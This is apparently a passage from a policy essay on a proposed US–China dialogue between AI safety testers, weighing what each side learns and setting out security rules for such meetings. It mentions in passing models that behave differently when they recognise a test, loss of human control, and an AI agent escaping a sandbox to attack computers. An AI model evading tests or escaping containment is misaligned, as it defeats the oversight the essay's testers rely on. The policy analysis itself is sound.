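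Americans could fill some gaps in their knowledge without an exchange. According to Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists by June 2026, even at international conferences that both attended. The marginal harm test counts only what China could not have got without the meeting. American gains should be counted the same way, which excludes anything a CAISI tester could have learned from a translated report.

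Studying Chinese models without China's cooperation may be getting harder. ICAS, a research institute in Washington, relayed reports in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models' weights, CAISI could no longer study those models freely, and talking with Chinese testers would be more useful. But the testers might say less, because the officials reportedly discussed making leaks punishable under national security law.

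### What former officials expect from talks

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued for dialogue on intelligence grounds at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Chow, Chu said that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She called this self-preservation and said that without contact, the United States would no longer be able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

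A Chinese security official could quote that last phrase as proof that the Americans want talks in order to spy. The claim is also about dialogue in general. Chu's experience was in export controls, and she didn't describe what testers in particular would learn.

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, former officials who take part in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, discussed them in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (1 July 2026). Edelman said that the talks depend on mutual interest, since the two governments don't trust each other. He had heard Chinese counterparts worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He had also heard from Beijing that the Chinese government couldn't keep up with the technology, which he considered a very important admission.

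This is decent evidence that Americans learn things by talking to Chinese experts, but weaker evidence for an official exchange, because Edelman heard these things without one. Hass added that some of the unofficial meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others achieved a lot. The United States might therefore abandon a useful exchange after one unproductive session, or continue a useless one in the hope that the next session will be better.

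### What American testers could find out

An American tester could probably learn most about how good the Chinese testers are. In a meeting, an American could ask how many attempts Shanghai AI Laboratory had allowed in the hacking tests behind its reassuring 2025 result, what tools it had given the models, and what it had done when a model refused to try. If the lab had allowed one attempt, provided no tools and counted refusals as failures to hack, the result would mean little. US officials would want to know that before a Chinese company released the weights of a much stronger model.

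Chinese specialists could also help with tests in Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation to be especially useful for testing models in several languages, which takes linguistic and cultural expertise. A safeguard that stops a dangerous request in English might fail to stop the same request in a Chinese dialect.

Americans could also learn who has influence in Beijing. Asia Society warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The foreign and commerce ministries can hold talks but can't direct the military, the security services or the planning agencies. Cai Qi, who is effectively Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role on the Party commission above the internet regulator and could become important to the dialogue. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumor that China might send him to the first meeting.

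Asia Society compiled this map of Chinese officials largely from public sources, so Americans don't need a meeting to get the organization chart. A meeting could show them how the officials work in practice, including which delegates answer questions without checking with a superior and whether a document promised in the first round arrives before the second. Asia Society would also watch for Zeng Yi, the safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because his inclusion would indicate how Beijing intended to approach the talks.

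The United States would gain most clearly from discussing incident reporting. In January 2025, RAND noted that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it. The regulations are public, but China's experience of running them isn't. An American official could ask how many reports arrive, how many are trivial, and which kinds of failure companies try to hide. A Chinese official could answer without revealing a test question or anything about how to build a model. The Americans could then use the answers to design their own rules. RAND thinks the United States has more to learn from China about such nontechnical measures than about technical safety.

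### Kimmel's survey of 13 experts

Kimmel's survey comes closest to measuring what an official dialogue might achieve, though it measures the prospects of different topics, not what each country would learn. Kimmel asked each expert to score 12 topics from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that talks between the governments would lead to meaningful progress, and value was the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

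The seven former officials had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, while the other six people came from unofficial talks and AI safety work. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about it. They rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

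When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: the risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from terrorists and other non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

These results are imprecise. If one person changed a score from 2 to 5, the average would rise by 0.43 points in a group of seven and by 0.5 in a group of six. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the order of two topics with similar averages. Kimmel also relied on his own contacts and on referrals, so people with different views of dialogue may be missing.

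The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking, because people who have sat through failed negotiations have good reason to expect less. But Kimmel didn't ask what either side might give away, and a feasible topic may not be safe. The best example is fixing software flaws. The former officials thought talks on it could succeed, but under Chinese rules the MSS can learn of a flaw before the manufacturer has fixed it.

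### Why China might gain more

The second premise is about how many new facts each side learns, but Washington should care more about their value. RAND judges that the United States quite clearly leads China in technical safety. If the Chinese learned a single unpublished way to get much better work out of a model, they would probably gain more than the Americans would from learning ten things about how Chinese laboratories run their tests.

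Moscow learned more science from the Soviet exchanges than Washington did, which supports this objection. Supporters of an AI exchange therefore need to explain why the stronger side would do better this time. One possible answer is that the Americans could choose subjects on which China has more experience, such as incident reporting. That answer wouldn't work for a session on capability elicitation.

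Another worry is that Chinese delegates would read from a script. The evidence comes mostly from the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the two sides expected different conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which is a different problem from a script and easier to fix because officials could agree on the agenda in advance.

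Better preparation wouldn't make delegates more open, though. The worst delegation for the United States would consist of experts ordered to ask questions and answer none. They would understand everything they heard, whereas a diplomat reading a statement would miss most of it. The Americans would probably notice within a day that they were getting no answers, but they might have explained a lot by then.

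Official talks may also make Chinese specialists more willing to speak. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an event in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters partly because it gives them a "green light from the top" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). China Daily is a state newspaper and had a reason to quote supporters of dialogue, but Chan's point is plausible, because a tester at Shanghai AI Laboratory who knows that Xi approved the talks has less to fear from describing a failed experiment.

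### Whether safer Chinese models protect Americans

The third premise is easiest to defend when the risk is misuse. According to the Carnegie Endowment's commentary, Chinese models can be expected soon to have capabilities, and pose risks, comparable to those of leading American ones. A model built in either country, on this view, can help someone cause catastrophic harm anywhere. MacCarthy cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. If an American tester helped its developer fix that, people in both countries would be safer. MacCarthy also cites a warning that a cyberattack on Chinese factories could disrupt the world economy as badly as the Covid pandemic did.

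RAND worries that people use safer systems more boldly. This counts against this premise, because heavier use can cancel out the gain in safety. If American advice halves the chance that a system fails each time someone uses it, but people then use it three times as often, the expected number of failures rises by half.

The seriousness of this risk depends on the advice. A method for proving that a model reliably follows orders might well lead someone to put it in charge of a warship, whereas making it better at refusing to design a virus would not. Some safety methods can also be used to instill whatever values the developer chooses. RAND's example is a training technique that rewards the answers people rate highly, which can teach a model to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology.

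At the same event as Chan, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed subjects somewhere in between. He suggested comparing ways to test for loss of human control, to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and to build sandboxes, which are closed computer environments meant to contain a model. A better sandbox in Shanghai would make an AI agent less likely to escape and attack American computers. It would also let a Chinese laboratory experiment more safely with stronger agents, so some of RAND's worry remains.

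### Cai Cuihong's demand for reciprocity

An exchange that mostly benefited the United States might not last long, because China can leave. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University, set out one Chinese view of acceptable terms in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), just as Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. Cai argues that cooperation must be reciprocal. In Cai's view, China can support exchanges on testing methods, shared terms for risks, and test formats that work in both countries, but not an arrangement in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection.

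Cai says China would not treat one country's own test results as an international standard, or let safety tests become an excuse for intrusive audits of a model's weights, training data or core engineering details. The Americans would give up little by accepting the limit on audits in an exchange of practices, since they can discuss how to run a test without seeing any of that material. The objection to national test results is more awkward because CAISI publishes its own verdicts on Chinese models.

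Cai doesn't speak for the government, but her views are not unusual among Chinese experts. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share the risk. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, draws a similar conclusion from earlier US–China talks, which could last when they were regular and narrow in scope and both governments saw some value in them.

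American officials can hardly persuade Beijing to join an exchange by arguing that the United States would learn more from it. But an exchange can be fair without being equal on every subject. Chinese officials could explain what they had learned from incident reports, and American testers could explain how to report a score so that others can check it. Each side would learn something useful while giving up little.

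This kind of reciprocity also doesn't require a bargain over how each country restrains its own companies. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to share their best practices regularly, without either adopting a practice only because the other has agreed to. Chan's "selective sharing" would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and then expand. Starting slowly would let the Americans find out, before revealing much themselves, whether their Chinese counterparts answer questions.

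### Weighing the gain against the loss

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

net value = benefit − h × p × (1 − q)

Here h is the harm to the United States if China obtained everything sensitive that the delegates could reveal on a subject and could have got none of it elsewhere. The probability that China obtains this information from the delegates is p, and q is the share of the information's value that China could have obtained anyway, about as easily. The benefit includes what the Americans learn and any protection they get from safer Chinese models.

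Suppose h is 100, p is 0.3 and the benefit is 8. These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter as long as harm and benefit use the same ones.

| q | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.73 | About 8 | About 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | −7 |

The meeting is worth holding if China could have got 90% of the value anyway, but not if it could have got only half. Two people could therefore agree about the benefit, the harm and the chance of a leak, and still disagree about whether to hold the meeting. An official who thought the two figures equally likely would calculate an expected harm of 9, slightly more than the benefit, and should refuse.

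To think about q in months, suppose a technique will be equally useful in each of the next ten months, until new models make it obsolete. If a Chinese laboratory would have discovered it after one month, it would have had the technique for nine of the ten months anyway, so q is 0.9. If the laboratory would have needed five months, q is 0.5. The meeting breaks even if it would have needed a little under three months.

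The result also depends on p and the benefit. If the Americans could halve p to 0.15 by preparing their delegates better, the expected loss at q = 0.5 would fall from 15 to 7.5, and the meeting would be just worth holding. The benefit should include only what the Americans couldn't learn by other means. For example, a total benefit of 20 might fall to 8 after subtracting the 60% they could get from Chinese publications and their own tests. If Chinese users responded to safer models by taking more risks, the benefit would shrink further and could become negative.

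The formula works best for one subject at a time. Averaging over a whole meeting could obscure a very damaging half hour on hacking techniques if the other two days, on how to report scores, were harmless. The formula also fits recruitment poorly, because q would have to be the chance that the MSS would have recruited the same person without the meeting.

There is some evidence that q is high for ordinary testing methods. The main guides and software are public, and Chinese laboratories run similar tests. Chinese developers are also catching up. China Daily reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A laboratory that is nearly level with its rivals will probably make most discoveries soon after they do.

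The convergence in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores can also converge when tests become too easy or developers train on them. A company can also build an excellent model without being good at testing how it could be misused. If CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is more accurate, some American secrets could stay useful for a while.

Some information would probably be hard for China to get without an exchange. It can't download the classified hacking tests or the results for unreleased American models, and it can't easily get the tacit knowledge that testers acquire from months of practice.

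American officials could estimate q for a particular technique before deciding whether to discuss it. They could give a few capable engineers the public literature, a Chinese model and a normal computing budget, and measure how long the engineers took to find the technique. If it took a week, keeping the technique secret would protect very little. If the engineers still hadn't found it after three months, the delegates should not discuss it.

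## Security rules for meetings with a rival state's scientists

Delegates discussing a harmless subject can stray into a sensitive one, so American officials would need rules for the conversation as well as a safe agenda. There seems to be no public rulebook for meetings between AI evaluators, but officials could put one together from existing rules on foreign visitors, security clearances and research. The most detailed of these is the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order of 31 March that covers visits to the department's sites, including the nuclear weapons laboratories. CAISI's visitors come under a different order, the Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), but CAISI could copy much of what the Energy Department does.

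Suppose CAISI invites four specialists from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two from CAICT to the Maryland campus of its parent agency, NIST. They will spend two days discussing how to report uncertainty in test scores. A model that scores 40% on 50 tasks might have scored 30% or 50% on a different 50 tasks of the same kind. Evaluators usually express this as a margin of error. For 95% confidence, the simplest formula gives

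1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.136

or about 13.6 percentage points either way. That formula is in any statistics textbook, but testers also face harder choices, such as how to count repeated attempts at the same task. If the two countries made those choices differently, they could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

### Vetting the visitors

A Commerce employee can request access for a foreign visitor as little as 24 hours ahead, according to the Department of Commerce. That leaves little time to learn about the visitor. The Department of Energy requires "indices checks", which are searches of other government agencies' records, before any Chinese visitor gets access to its sites, and it recommends submitting the request at least 45 days ahead. Its counterintelligence officers also consult a tiered list of "organizations of concern".

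CAISI could do some of the work itself with NIST's research security framework. The November 2025 version, *Safeguarding International Science*, adds a matrix for rating a collaboration's risk. A related NIST checklist covers researchers, travel, products and services, funding, and publications and collaborations. Reviewers answer its questions from public sources and from what the applicant tells them. In the example, they might find that a delegate who claims to have worked at CAICT since 2021 listed CNITSEC, the evaluation center inside the MSS, as their employer on a 2023 paper. CAISI should then ask for a different delegate.

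The Energy Department's order shows how intrusive such checks can become. Chinese visitors must complete a supplementary questionnaire, and researchers from most other countries must supply a CV that lists every job since they were 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. CAISI should probably ask only for names, current employers, job titles and recent publications, which would be enough for a meeting about margins of error. Bessent told his New York audience in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If CAISI demanded complete career histories and China reciprocated, Americans visiting Shanghai would have to give their hosts the same information, which is what a talent spotter wants.

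Senior Energy Department officials can suspend the advance reviews when they receive foreign representatives at headquarters for visits of up to a day. Planners should avoid a similar exception for CAISI, because a vice minister's courtesy call could then turn into an unvetted technical session.

Even thorough vetting works best against people whom American agencies already know about.

### Topics and slides

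Energy Department hosts must state in advance what information a visitor will see, why, and whether it concerns a "sensitive subject". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the department's research sites, defines the term in *Sensitive Subjects*. The term covers unclassified subjects under export controls, research areas that the department's risk matrix restricts, and a few protected categories such as information about computer vulnerabilities.

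CAISI's list for the two days could be more specific. The delegates may discuss:

- formulas for margins of error
- how to count repeated attempts
- how to compare two models that took the same test
- examples from published benchmarks.

They may not discuss:

- the contents or size of private tests
- results for unreleased models
- ways to raise a score
- the scores at which the government takes action.

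Margins of error can reveal the size of a test, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an American's slide gives a model's score as 40% on both a hacking test and a biology test, with margins of 5.5 points for hacking and 15.2 for biology. Anyone in the audience can calculate that the Americans have about 300 hacking tasks and 40 biology questions, which hints at their priorities.

A security officer without statistical training would probably approve that slide. A NIST template recommends that a research security team include experts in various subjects, and here the team needs someone who understands margins of error. That person could replace the real scores with invented ones or with public benchmark results without weakening the statistics lesson. The reviewer should also remove speaker notes and hidden data from the file.

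### Export controls

An American can break export rules without sending anything abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national in the United States about controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Letting a visitor inspect equipment or read a document can also count if it reveals the technology. NOAA's *Technology Controls and Foreign National Access* (2006), an order from the Commerce Department's weather agency, therefore requires staff to prevent both actual and deemed releases to visitors. Meeting in Shenzhen wouldn't avoid the rules, because the same conversation there would be an ordinary export.

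The regulations don't cover published information, such as a paper that anyone can download or a talk at a conference open to the public. Similarly, the Energy Department doesn't require its usual approval when a foreign national wants nonsensitive information that is already public, or that scientists have documented they will publish. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the previous version of the order, says this is because everyone already has access to the information.

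CAISI could use this exemption by publishing its slides and any software for calculating margins online two weeks before the meeting. It would first have to check that it was allowed to publish them. Once they were online, the presentation would need no export license and would do almost no additional harm. The delegates would still need to be careful when answering questions.

The export check also depends on which institutions are invited. Because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List, Americans generally need a license to give it unpublished technology, including technology they could share freely with most other Chinese institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory would be easier to invite if it faced no comparable restriction on the day of the meeting, but CAISI would have to verify that.

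### The threat briefing

The Americans need to know how a recruiter might approach them. NIST already offers training on foreign recruitment, travel risks, and "non-traditional" collectors, who gather information without being professional spies. The *SEAD 3 Toolkit*, a set of federal awareness materials, includes posters warning that intelligence services approach employees in person and pose as colleagues.

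Staff will need more than a poster to handle a reasonable question from a friendly statistician. A better briefing would cover the six visitors' backgrounds and the barred topics, then rehearse the difficult moments. The briefer could play a visitor who remarks that CAISI's margins of error look surprisingly small and wonders aloud how many tasks it takes to get them that low.

The briefing should also explain the law on talent recruitment programs. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the ban on agency staff joining any foreign talent program. It also defines a narrower class of "malign" programs, mainly to keep their members from receiving federal research awards. A malign program is connected to China, another country of concern, or certain listed institutions, and offers a reward for harmful conduct such as transferring intellectual property without permission or recruiting other researchers.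 Free foreign travel or an honorary title can count as a reward.

The act allows scholarly presentations and open international exchanges, and attending a scientific meeting is not the same as joining a program. But if a visitor offers a tester an honorary professorship over dinner, the tester should decline and tell the security office. Staff borrowed from other agencies may need more explanation, since federal research security policies "evolved from ad hoc agency policies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*.

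### During the two days

CAISI should hold the meeting in a conference room well away from the computers it uses to test models. Commerce's rules require the host to keep visitors under continuous escort or observation. The Energy Department also requires hosts to have enough technical knowledge to understand what their visitors are doing. This is sensible because an escort who can't follow a discussion of statistics won't notice when it turns to hacking.

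The Americans should use borrowed laptops that contain only the approved slides, and keep them off CAISI's internal network. They should leave their work phones outside and accept no memory sticks. These precautions matter even more in Shenzhen, where the hosts would control the building. The Americans should assume that somebody could read any device they left in a hotel room there. The Energy Department's order would be of little help in Shenzhen because it exempts unclassified events outside the United States.

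At least two Americans should be present for every conversation, including those at meals. One should know the subject well enough to recognize a slip. Another team member should take notes without joining in, recording who asked about a barred topic and in what words. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories kept delegations together for similar reasons in the 1990s.

On the first morning, an American explains why repeated attempts can mislead. Suppose a model tries each of 50 tasks ten times and succeeds in 200 of the 500 attempts. If a tester treats these as 500 independent results, the margin of error falls from 13.6 points to 4.3. But if the model always passes the same 20 tasks and always fails the other 30, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the margin should still be 13.6.

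A visitor then asks whether the models in CAISI's hacking tests usually behave that way. The question is relevant and may be innocent, but a truthful answer would reveal how much repetition helps an unreleased model. The chair replies that private test results are outside the agenda and offers an example from a public benchmark. All the Americans should use the same sentence to decline questions on any barred topic, whether or not the answer would be sensitive, so that visitors can't infer anything from a refusal.

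At lunch, the visitor asks a tester how many attempts are normally worth paying for. The tester starts to answer, but a colleague suggests saving the question for the afternoon session, where the chair can decline to answer it. The interruption is awkward, but two colleagues who have rehearsed it can make it sound natural.

On the second day, the visitors explain how their laboratories calculate margins. The Americans should expect them to refuse some questions too. The two sides end by writing a one-page summary of what each explained, which would make the meeting easier to defend later.

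### After the visitors leave

Counterintelligence staff should debrief each American separately within a day or two, before memories merge. They should ask which questions came up more than once, who showed interest in a delegate's personal life, and what the delegate said that wasn't on the slides. The Energy Department's counterintelligence officers already debrief hosts and escorts. The department also requires a record within 15 days of a visit, but it mainly covers whether and when the visit took place. CAISI would need a fuller account of the conversation.

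The main federal rule on reporting foreign contacts is SEAD 3, a directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017), the official who sets security clearance policy across the government. It applies to people who have access to classified information or hold jobs in which they could seriously damage national security. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) extends the directive's reporting duties to contractors with clearances.

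SEAD 3 lets agencies decide how staff should report official contacts, so it wouldn't by itself require a report on the two days in Maryland. It does require staff to report any private contact that involves an exchange of personal information, and any continuing association that creates affection or personal obligation. They don't have to report limited or casual contact in public. A tester probably wouldn't have to report a visitor's thank-you note, but probably would have to report a later message asking about the tester's sick father.

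Staff covered by the directive must also report attempts to draw out classified information or other information specifically protected by law. The report should include the date, the people involved, the method of contact and the information sought. This wording leaves a gap for AI evaluators. An unpublished way to raise a hacking score may be valuable without being classified or specifically protected by law, and some testers may have neither a clearance nor a sensitive job. CAISI should therefore require every delegate to report questions about any barred topic.

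Three weeks later, one of the visitors sends a tester a draft paper through a personal email account. The visitor asks for comments and invites the tester to lecture in Shanghai, with the university paying for the flight. This may be ordinary academic courtesy, but Xu Yanjun's colleagues approached the engineer from GE Aviation the same way. The tester should forward the message to a shared office address, where a colleague can help answer the statistical questions and a security officer can review the invitation. If CAISI wants to accept, it should make the trip official and pay for it.

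### What each precaution leaves uncovered

The table matches these measures to the four objections: recruitment, revealing which threats worry Washington, passing on capability-elicitation skills, and participants who answer to the Chinese state.

| Measure | Objections it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | State control; recruitment, slightly | A genuine scientist may still have to report to the MSS |
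| Topic list | Revealed threats; capability elicitation | The list shows what the Americans want to protect |
| Slide review | Revealed threats; capability elicitation | Delegates improvise answers |
| Export-control check | Capability elicitation | Much useful advice is not controlled |
| Threat briefing | Recruitment | A tester may recognize an offer and still want it |
| Clean devices and escorts | State control; revealed threats | People can remember what they hear |
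| Paired delegates | Recruitment; capability elicitation | The partner may miss a slip |
| Agreed refusals | Revealed threats | A pause or an expression can give an answer away |
| Debriefing and contact reports | Recruitment | They depend on honesty and memory, and come after any leak |
| Review of follow-up messages | Recruitment | A delegate can use a private account |

Several measures make recruitment harder, but none stops a Chinese participant from repeating what an American said. The only reliable protection against state control is therefore to limit what the Americans say.

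### Slips, delays and suspicion

Conversation is hard to police because there is so much of it. Suppose each of six Americans answers 30 unplanned questions over the two days, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of revealing something from the barred list. The chance of getting through all 180 answers without a slip is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. If a good briefing halves the error rate, the chance rises to about 41%. These rates are invented, but they show why careful delegates can't make a dangerous subject safe. A single slip could do serious harm in a meeting on hacking techniques, while most slips in a meeting on margins of error would be minor.

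Strict rules can also make a meeting pointless. If the Americans decline half the questions, the visitors will probably do the same, and neither side will learn much more than it could have from reading the other's papers. COMEX, which screened Soviet visitors during the Cold War, sometimes imposed conditions that universities found impossible to follow.

Security checks also take time. The Shenzhen summit came only 55 days after Xi's September visit ended. If the Chinese delegation had needed 45 days of checks, the two governments would have had ten days to choose a subject and exchange names.

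The Energy Department has changed how much it checks foreign visitors. In *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments*, Poneman (2010) called some of the requirements "unnecessary administrative burdens" and dropped advance indices checks for most visitors from sensitive countries who would enter only lower-security areas and see no sensitive information. The 2026 order requires those checks for every Chinese visitor it covers. Stronger Chinese science and more documented theft may justify the change, but the same visit can now take much longer to arrange.

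CAISI could keep the burden reasonable by adjusting the rules to the subject of each meeting. A meeting based entirely on published slides needs only basic vetting and a short debrief. Full record searches make more sense if the delegates will discuss how to contain an AI agent. Discussing the contents of biological tests would be unwise however thorough the vetting.

The most harmful side effect could be suspicion of Chinese American staff. The written rules are meant to prevent this. According to NIST, proper research security "treats everyone equally, without xenophobia, prejudice or discrimination". The Energy Department's order exempts dual citizens who hold American citizenship, and Berkeley Lab explains that it doesn't apply to naturalized citizens. Green-card holders still count as foreign nationals, although export rules generally treat them like citizens. A Chinese green-card holder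 at an Energy laboratory couldn't host the delegation from Shanghai, even if they were the only staff member who understood both the statistics and the language.

Neutral rules can still affect people unequally. Under SEAD 3, an employee with close relatives or old friends in China will have more contacts to report than a colleague without such ties. Reporting them all conscientiously creates a longer file, which may make the employee look risky. Staff must also report colleagues for any activity that raises doubts about their eligibility for a clearance, a standard vague enough to let prejudice influence who gets reported. After the failed prosecutions of the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese origin would have reason to fear such reports.

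A manager might avoid the problem by quietly sending somebody else to the meeting. CAISI could discourage that by choosing delegates before security staff review them, requiring a written reason for removing anyone, and letting that person respond. Debriefers should ask every delegate the same questions.

### Formats proposed for the AI dialogue

Published proposals for the dialogue say more about who should attend than about security. Camp and Bachman (2025) were working at Sandia National Laboratories when they wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, before Trump and Xi had agreed to talk. They suggested an official dialogue on military AI alongside unofficial and semi-official talks with more scientists and engineers. They wanted the national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, to help run those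 talks.

The laboratories have useful experience, but a law passed in December 2024 is an obstacle to hosting such a meeting at Sandia. It bars Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless a senior Energy Department official grants a waiver and certifies to Congress that the visit is in the national security interest. Sandia's staff could more easily help run a meeting somewhere else. They would need careful briefing, because some of them may know nuclear secrets as well as AI.

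MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings without bargaining. This has a security advantage, since delegates who don't need a deal are under less pressure to reveal something to get one. They would also keep export controls, access to American models and pressure over China's open-source policy off the agenda. But regular meetings give people time to pass on tacit knowledge and form the friendships that recruiters exploit. CAISI could rotate some delegates while keeping one or two experienced people who would notice if a counterpart's questions changed.

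Their first list of risks covers hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Unreliability is the best topic to start with, because discussing how often a model invents facts or writes defective code is much less dangerous for Americans than discussing how to make it hack.

MacCarthy and Schonander also quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who wants both countries to bring experts in AI, cybersecurity and intelligence, along with people from the laboratories. Intelligence officers might quickly recognize probing questions, but their presence would confirm Chinese suspicions and put people who know other secrets in the room. The officers could provide most of the same benefit by briefing the delegates before the meeting and debriefing them after it.

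The incident channel needs different rules because nobody can spend 45 days vetting the person who answers an emergency call. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't identify who would staff it. The two governments could name and vet a small group of officials in advance, and agree on a form covering what happened, which systems are at risk and what help the sender needs. An American official on duty could then warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent without deciding alone which details are safe to share.
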